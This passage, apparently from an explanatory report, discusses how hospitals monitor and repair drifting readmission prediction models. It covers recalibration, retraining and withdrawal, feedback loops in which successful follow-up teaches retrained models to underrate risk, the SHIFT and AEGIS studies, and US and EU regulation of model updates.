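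A hospital can't observe that bias directly, so it can't confirm that the bias has stayed constant. It can at least compare the date of an alarm with the dates of changes in staffing, training or the rules for booking visits. The Duke workshops, where staff described using the score less over the years, suggest such changes are common.

### What hospitals do in practice

Monitoring seems to be much less common than research on it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. The review counted products with plans, so it doesn't show how many hospitals monitor the tools. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* also notes that few recent reports describe monitoring systems in operation.

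Much of the work is organisational, as Mayo's Control Tower team shows. The team spent six months building the platform, and four people took monthly turns checking it. They checked every Monday for problems from the weekend and every Thursday to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong.

The team had also planned to collect outcomes (whether patients received palliative care), but this required a separate data pipeline, which it never built because other tasks took priority. As a result, a well-resourced hospital ran its model for years without routinely checking its calibration. A readmission team would have an easier job because its hospital already records most of the outcomes it needs.

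Most of the 14 faults that Faust and colleagues list from 2019 to 2023 were technical, mainly involving databases, servers and software updates. Only the troponin entry describes a shift in an input's values. The team compiled the list from old emails, so it can't be used to estimate how often each kind of fault occurs. Slow drift is also less likely to appear in such a list than a server failure that everyone noticed.

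Team members could also disagree about the same chart. Faust and colleagues give the example of a 5% shift in an input, which one person might ignore and another might want to fix immediately. The team discussed such cases by email. It used a colour code to tell clinicians about problems. Yellow meant scores might be out of date and staff should use them with caution. Red meant staff should stop using the tool, for example because an input was completely missing.

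*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo's radiology department monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts report technical failures every day, staff review control charts every week, and each algorithm has a yearly review that includes feedback from its users. The department released its first algorithm in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024.

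Some of the most useful findings came from counting how often each algorithm ran each week. The count fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the system stopped sending those images to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the technical systems had cut off the images, and the department retired the algorithm because the department already had an alternative. A readmission model could stop scoring patients in a similar way if a hospital renamed a ward, and a daily count of scores would reveal the problem long before any readmission data arrived.

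## Updating, retraining or withdrawing a model

After a drift alarm, a hospital still has to choose a repair. The table lists six, from least to most invasive. Starting at the top usually makes sense because the first repairs leave most of the model unchanged, need less data and are easier to reverse.

| Repair | Error it corrects | Data it needs | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a data feed | Missing, renamed or newly measured inputs | Recent inputs, but no outcomes | Scores that someone has already adjusted to make up for the fault |
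| Move the threshold | Too many or too few patients on the follow-up list | Recent scores, and outcomes to check the new cut-off | Care for patients near the cut-off, if their real risk has changed |
| Correct the intercept | Scores that are all too high or too low by the same factor in the odds | Outcomes for a few thousand recent patients | Scores of any group that did not share the error |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | Scores that are also too extreme or too close together | More outcomes, including enough high-risk patients | As above, and very high or low scores if the new slope is wrong |
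| Retrain | Changed weights, or useful inputs that the model lacks | Full inputs and outcomes for many thousands of patients | The ranking of patients in small groups |
| Withdraw | None, but it stops staff acting on bad scores | Evidence that decisions would be better without the score | Care for patients whom nobody would otherwise notice |

### Data feeds and thresholds

When a change to an information system causes a technical error, correcting the error can restore a model's performance without changing the model, as Davis and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on open questions in updating. The Mayo Clinic team made this kind of repair when it linked a new troponin code to the old input.

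A hospital should check the data feed for faults before adjusting the model, because the adjustment can hide them. Suppose missing diagnosis codes lower everyone's predicted odds by a factor of 1.30, and the hospital raises the model's intercept to compensate. Six months later, a technician restores the codes. The predicted odds are now too high by the same factor, although each repair was reasonable by itself.

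Moving the cut-off changes who gets a service but leaves the scores as they are. If a model overstates everyone's odds by a factor of 1.30, a patient with a true risk of 20% scores about 24.5%. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 24.5% selects the same patients as correcting every score and keeping the cut-off at 20%. But the error remains for any clinic or call centre that applies its own cut-off to the score, and for any cost-benefit calculation that uses the predicted risk.

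A hospital that sets its cut-off to match staffing can adjust it using recent scores alone. But scores sometimes rise because patients are sicker, and raising the cut-off to keep the list at its usual length then leaves out people who would have qualified the year before.

### Recalibration

The simplest correction to the scores themselves adds one number, α, to every patient's log-odds:

logit(new p) = α + logit(old p)

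The hospital takes a set of recent patients whose 30 days have passed and finds the α that makes their corrected risks add up to the actual number of readmissions. If the model predicts a readmission rate of 9.3% and the actual rate is 7.3%, α is about −0.26, which divides each patient's odds of readmission by 1.30.

Even a single correction factor takes more data to estimate than a small hospital collects in a month. With 1,000 discharges, the estimate could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, nearly as much as the error it should correct. With 5,000, it would typically be off by no more than about a tenth.

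If the scores are also too extreme, the hospital can estimate a slope, β, as well:

logit(new p) = α + β × logit(old p)

This is a logistic regression whose only input is the old score. In the earlier example, where the true weights had shrunk to 70% of their old size, α = −0.66 and β = 0.7 would correct every score. Correcting only the intercept would have lowered them all, including the low scores that were already too low. But a hospital with 1,000 discharges could estimate the slope β only to within about 0.25, so it could hardly tell 0.7 from 1.

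Neither formula changes the order of the patients as long as β is positive, so a hospital with a capacity rule gains nothing from recalibration unless it also uses the predicted risks for something else.

When a hospital uses a risk cut-off to assign follow-up, recalibrating the model can substantially change who receives it. Recalibrating the VA surgical readmission model six times restored its accuracy but lowered its sensitivity, because fewer patients reached the fixed cut-off. A hospital that has already raised its cut-off to compensate for inflated scores has to lower it again when it recalibrates. Otherwise it corrects the same error twice, and patients with a true risk between 20% and 24.5% lose their follow-up.

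A single recalibration curve for all patients can also harm a minority. Suppose that among patients with a score of 20%, 91% are men with a true risk of 16% and 9% are women with a true risk of 24%. Recalibration would give them all a score of about 16.7%. The men's scores would be nearly right, but the error for the women would grow from 4 percentage points to more than 7. Separate curves for men and women would solve this if the hospital had enough women to fit one.

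### Retraining and withdrawal

Only retraining can correct the individual weights, and it also lets developers add inputs the old model lacked. It requires far more data. An old and rather crude rule of thumb is to have ten readmissions per input. For a model with 27 inputs and a readmission rate of 7.3%, that means about 3,700 discharges, or seven months at a hospital with 500 a month. By one account, Epic's developers had more than 275,000 admissions. If a small hospital retrains such a model on its own patients, the new weights may be unreliable.

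Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations could pool their data through health information exchanges, which pass records between providers. This would increase the sample size and capture some of the readmissions to other hospitals. But a pooled model would again reflect the average of several hospitals.

Withdrawing a model is sometimes the safest choice. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. Whether to withdraw a readmission model depends on what would replace it. If the model overestimates risk but still ranks patients well, switching it off would discard a useful ranking. A point score or a nurse's review may do better if the ranking has failed.

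When a hospital withdraws a model, a call centre that phones everyone on the model's follow-up list needs another way to decide whom to phone, preferably before the model is switched off. Davis and colleagues write that staff need to know when a model is paused or updated, and that they may notice a tool is failing before monitoring detects the problem. The American College of Surgeons' risk calculator shows a banner after an update so that surgeons expect some predictions to change.

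### A readmission model that moved between hospitals

To choose between these repairs, a hospital needs to know which patients have wrong scores and why. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed a method called SHIFT to find this out. They tested it on a model that predicts 30-day readmission for heart failure patients. The model came from an academic hospital, and they applied it to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The study therefore examined drift between two hospitals, not drift over time.

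SHIFT compares a model's errors in the two settings, first for groups and then for individual inputs. For example, a model might be wrong about 15% of a group at the first hospital and 25% at the second. SHIFT estimates how often the model would be wrong if the group's inputs changed to match the second hospital but patients with the same inputs kept the same risk. If that estimate is 22%, covariate shift accounts for 7 points of the 10-point increase and concept shift for the other 3.

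SHIFT uses one part of the data to search for a group of patients with a large loss of accuracy and the rest to test whether the loss is real. The separate test is needed because a search through many groups will always find one that looks bad by chance. In the readmission test, the group had to include at least 5% of patients and have a loss of more than 2 percentage points. If a group passes the test, SHIFT checks which inputs could explain its loss on their own.

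Average accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points from the academic hospital to the safety-net hospital. That drop alone is weak evidence of a problem, because the readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital, so a rule that predicted "no readmission" for everyone would also have lost 6.1 points. There is stronger evidence in a group that made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients, where accuracy fell by 15.4 points because of covariate shift.

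The number of emergency department visits best explained both kinds of shift and was also the model's most important input. Singh and colleagues reasoned that when one input explains both, its definition may have changed. They checked the extraction code and found that the two hospitals had counted visits differently. After they corrected the count, covariate shift no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any group.

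So the repair was the first one in the table, although a hospital that saw accuracy fall might have gone straight to retraining. A retrained model could have learned a new weight for the mismatched count and performed well until someone fixed the count. The study doesn't report the model's accuracy after the correction, and a loss that is no longer statistically significant may not have disappeared entirely.

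Singh and colleagues also compared full retraining with a targeted update, but only for a different model, which predicts whether people have public health insurance and which they moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. The targeted update used the old prediction and demographic inputs, and changed predictions only in the group that SHIFT had identified.

| Update to the insurance model | AUROC, everyone | AUROC, group harmed by the move | AUROC, group harmed by full retraining |
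|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 0.590 | not reported |
| Full retraining | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Targeted update | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

Full retraining helped most people but seems to have harmed a group whom the original model had served better. The evidence for that harm is weak because the group was small. The group's 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.246 to 0.592 after full retraining and from 0.468 to 0.836 after the targeted update. The intervals for the overall results also overlap. The comparison is a good reason to check results by group after any retraining, but it doesn't establish that targeted updates work better for readmission models.

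### How retraining can take follow-up away

Retraining can also teach a model to underestimate the risk of patients who benefit from follow-up, and more data does not fix this. When follow-up works, fewer high-risk patients are readmitted, and the record shows that they stayed out of hospital. A model trained on that record learns that such patients are low risk, so they lose the follow-up that kept them at home.

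Suppose a hospital follows up everyone with a predicted readmission risk of 20% or more, and follow-up prevents one readmission in five. A group of heart failure patients has a 22% risk without follow-up. Each year the hospital retrains the model on the previous year's records.

| Year | Group's score | Follow-up | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | Yes | 17.6% |
| 2 | 17.6% | No | 22% |
| 3 | 22% | Yes | 17.6% |

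Each new model fits the previous year's records perfectly, but the group still loses its follow-up every second year. If the hospital trained on several years at once, the score would fall between the two values and might still be too low.

The loop affects only patients near the cut-off, in this example those whose risk without follow-up is between 20% and 25%. If the programme prevented one readmission in eleven, as Kaiser's did in Northern California, the range would shrink to between 20% and 22%. A weaker programme therefore does less damage to its own model. Under a capacity rule there is no fixed range, and a patient who got follow-up last year can lose her place to someone who did not get it and has a lower true risk.

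Recalibration also uses recorded outcomes, so it can start a milder version of the loop by lowering the highest scores. But it can't single out the heart failure patients, because it adjusts equal scores by the same amount.

### A simulation in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with the records of about 130,000 intensive care patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the Boston database MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death and acute kidney injury, not readmission.

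In the first scenario, the team divided the records into ten periods. It trained a model on one period to predict death and applied it to the next. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, the team changed the record from died to survived, as if staff had acted on the prediction and saved them. It then retrained the model with those changes in place and repeated the process. After every round, it reset the cut-off so that the model would flag 90% of the patients who died.

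When only 5% of correct predictions led to a saved life, one retraining lowered the AUROC in the Boston data from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance then roughly stabilised. Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the feedback loop.

One assumption may partly explain why so few changed records have such a surprisingly large effect. The main runs also assume that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk die because staff neglect them. In an example with 1,000 patients, 100 die, and the model flags 90 of those deaths and correctly clears 500 survivors. Saving 5% of the 90 prevents four or five deaths, while neglect adds five among patients with low scores. The model's cut-off then has to fall a long way to keep flagging 90% of deaths. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also did harm without neglect, but the losses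 in their main results combine both effects.

The second scenario shows how one model can spoil another's training data. The team first used a kidney injury model, then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. The team assumed that preventing the injury also prevented the death, so the record again showed a very ill patient who survived. When staff acted successfully on half of the correct kidney predictions, 185 deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. This model overestimated risk, so the error doesn't always go in the same direction.

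In the third scenario, both models ran at once. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition, so the other prediction became out of date. This had little effect when staff acted on few predictions. When they acted on 75% of correct predictions, about 12,800 predictions became invalid, and the share of kidney predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.45 to 0.33. A hospital could limit this by recalculating every score after a change in treatment.

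The peer-reviewed version appeared in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2023. According to ACP Internist's summary, the first model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, the second lost 8% to 15%, and the two models in the third scenario reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These results are better evidence that the loop exists than of how large it would be for readmission. Kaiser's programme prevented about 9% of the expected readmissions among the patients assigned to it, which is within the range of success rates the team tested. But the simulation covers deaths within days in intensive care, and a readmission programme doesn't usually reset its cut-off to catch 90% of readmissions. Liu and colleagues later simulated readmission from a hospital ward and found that repeated retraining recovered the true risks only when the discharge rule left enough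 variation in how long similar patients stayed.

### Keeping the effect of follow-up out of the model

Updating, retraining or withdrawing a model should begin with a record of who received follow-up. Hospitals often know which patients they flagged but not which ones a nurse reached. Without that record, an analyst can't tell patients who were never at risk from those whom the programme kept out of hospital.

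The hospital could drop the treated patients from the training data. This removes the misleading outcomes, but it also removes many of the sickest patients. Vaid and colleagues warn that it leaves fewer examples of the outcome to learn from. If treatment records are poor, the hospital may have to drop everyone it flagged.

Alternatively, the model could take treatment as an input. At discharge, the hospital would set that input to "no follow-up" to estimate the patient's risk without it. In the simulation, models relied too heavily on this input and performed worse on later patients. None of the team's remedies fully restored performance. Real hospitals would have another difficulty, because staff choose whom to treat. If nurses mostly follow up frail patients, and frailty is missing from the record, follow-up may seem to raise readmission risk. Setting the input to "no follow-up" would then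 make the score too low.

A more careful version directly estimates the risk without treatment. The hospital trains the model on patients who had no follow-up and gives extra weight to those who resemble the treated ones, much as in the corrected monitoring charts. This depends on the same assumptions, which the hospital can't verify. If the hospital has a trustworthy estimate of how many readmissions follow-up prevents, it can also add those back. For example, if 20 of 100 treated patients return and the programme prevents one in eleven of the readmissions that would otherwise occur, about 22 patients would have returned without it. This corrects the group's average but can't show which patients benefited.

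The most reliable remedy is to hold out a few flagged patients, chosen at random, and give them only usual care. Their outcomes show the risk without follow-up, regardless of what staff knew or failed to record. But the hospital would be withholding help from people it believes to be at high risk, so that the model can work better for later patients. Those held out bear the risk and may get nothing in return, and the hospital might not ask for their consent if it treats the hold-out as routine maintenance.

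A hospital with 500 discharges a month that flags 15% of its patients would flag 900 a year. If it withheld follow-up from a tenth of them as a hold-out group, and follow-up worked as well as at Kaiser, about two more people a year would be readmitted. But the readmission rate among those 90 patients would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, too wide to guide an update. A single hospital would therefore put patients at risk without learning much, and the case for a hold-out is stronger in a large network.

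The objection is also weaker when a programme has more eligible patients than places. If 150 patients qualify for 100 places, 50 will go without however the places are assigned. Drawing lots among patients with similar scores would create a fair comparison group without reducing the number who get help. Random choice is hardest to defend when the service is proven to help and has room for everyone.

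### Who may change a vendor's model

A hospital can use any of the six repairs on a model it built itself or on a published score such as LACE+, which Vanderbilt calibrated to its own patients. With a vendor's model, the choice depends on the contract. Davis and colleagues report that licences may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and that vendors often document their training methods too poorly for a hospital to do either well.

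A hospital whose licence bars it from correcting a vendor model's predicted risks can still correct how its records feed into the model, choose the cut-off at which staff act, as Duke did with Epic's score, or stop using the model. If the model drifts, the hospital may have to wait for the next release. Some owners update their models regularly. The American College of Surgeons revises its surgical risk models twice a year, though a national update may still leave one hospital's scores too high or too low.

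The law mostly applies to the company that makes the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in August 2025 on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes which changes it may make to a device and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the guidance is not binding. It also applies only to software that counts as a medical device. A score that only helps staff to share out follow-up calls may not count as one, in which case no such plan governs its updates.

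In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and keep the clinical evidence up to date. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring after sale under Article 72. Not every duty applies yet, because the Act has transitional deadlines, as the Greek news site Newsbeast notes. Under Article 43(4), a manufacturer does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that it set out in advance in the technical documentation. According to Afdideh and colleagues, it is still unclear what counts as a "substantial modification", and no EU law yet offers an equivalent of the American plan.

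Neither system sets a numerical threshold at which a hospital must update or withdraw a model. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a 2026 review of AI in gynaecological cancer, lists the threshold for reapproving a changed model among the open questions. Slow drift can also go unreported to regulators. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse event reports on AI devices in the FDA's database, which concluded that drift can't be reported there because it is not an adverse event. The database would also be unlikely to include patients who should have had a phone call but didn't.

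### AEGIS, a framework for approving updates

Under the rules, manufacturers must work out for themselves how to judge whether an update is good enough. Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm developed AEGIS, a set of procedures for making that decision, and published it in npj Digital Medicine in October 2026. AEGIS has no legal authority to approve anything.

AEGIS keeps three sets of data. The training set grows with each round. A "golden" set of patients stays fixed, and no model ever trains on it, so every version takes the same test. A third set holds the newest patients, which AEGIS first uses to look for drift and then adds to the training set. After each retraining, fixed rules produce one of four decisions about the new model:

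- Reject, if a safety measure such as sensitivity is below its minimum.
- Clinical review, if performance is close to the minimum or has slipped too far below a fixed reference.
- Conditional approval, if there is minor drift or a concern about fairness.
- Approve, if the model passes every check.

A separate alarm covers the model already in use. This is useful because a hospital's current model and its proposed update can both be bad. Neither is then safe to use, and withdrawing the current model without replacing it becomes a serious option.

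The team tested the rules on a sepsis model over 11 rounds. The minimum sensitivity was 0.65, and the reference was 0.723, with a tolerance of 0.015. The table shows five of the rounds.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity of new model | Decision | Alarm for model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0.753 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Patients from a second hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval | No |
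| 7 | Clean data, with the second hospital's patients now in the training set | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted values | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

The decision in round 8 is odd. The new model was slightly worse than the one AEGIS had just sent for clinical review, and it was also further below the reference than the tolerance allows. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler version of their rules would have sent the new model for review. The full version apparently ignores the reference comparison when the alarm sounds. They present the result as a strength because a replacement is more urgent when the old model is failing, but a clinician might reasonably want to review the replacement.

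The team designed the later rounds to trigger particular decisions, so the results show that the rules work as written, but not that AEGIS would catch real drift. A separate test used unaltered patient data from two hospitals. At the chosen limit, the drift detector raised no false alarms. It caught all batches of 500 patients from the second hospital, but only 11% of batches of 200. The detector examines only inputs, so it would miss a pure concept shift. The study included no clinical evaluation, and the team describes its thresholds as illustrative.

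If a hospital used AEGIS for a readmission model, its golden set would become outdated. Suppose 9.3% of the patients in that set were readmitted and the true rate has since fallen to 7.3%. A correctly updated model would predict too few readmissions among them, with an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of about 1.27, and the rules could then reject the better model. In the team's second demonstration, which outlines brain tumours on scans, AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they did worse on the golden set than an earlier release. Four of the five scored higher on the newest scans than the earlier release had scored on the newest scans of its time. The later scans may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that the rejected versions were better. A hospital would need a rule for replacing the patients in its golden set.

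Retraining is the other difficulty. AEGIS adds each new batch to the training set once experts have confirmed the outcomes. If a nurse's follow-up keeps a patient out of hospital, "not readmitted" is the correct outcome, so the patient's record would pass that check. It would still train the next model to treat similar patients as not needing follow-up.
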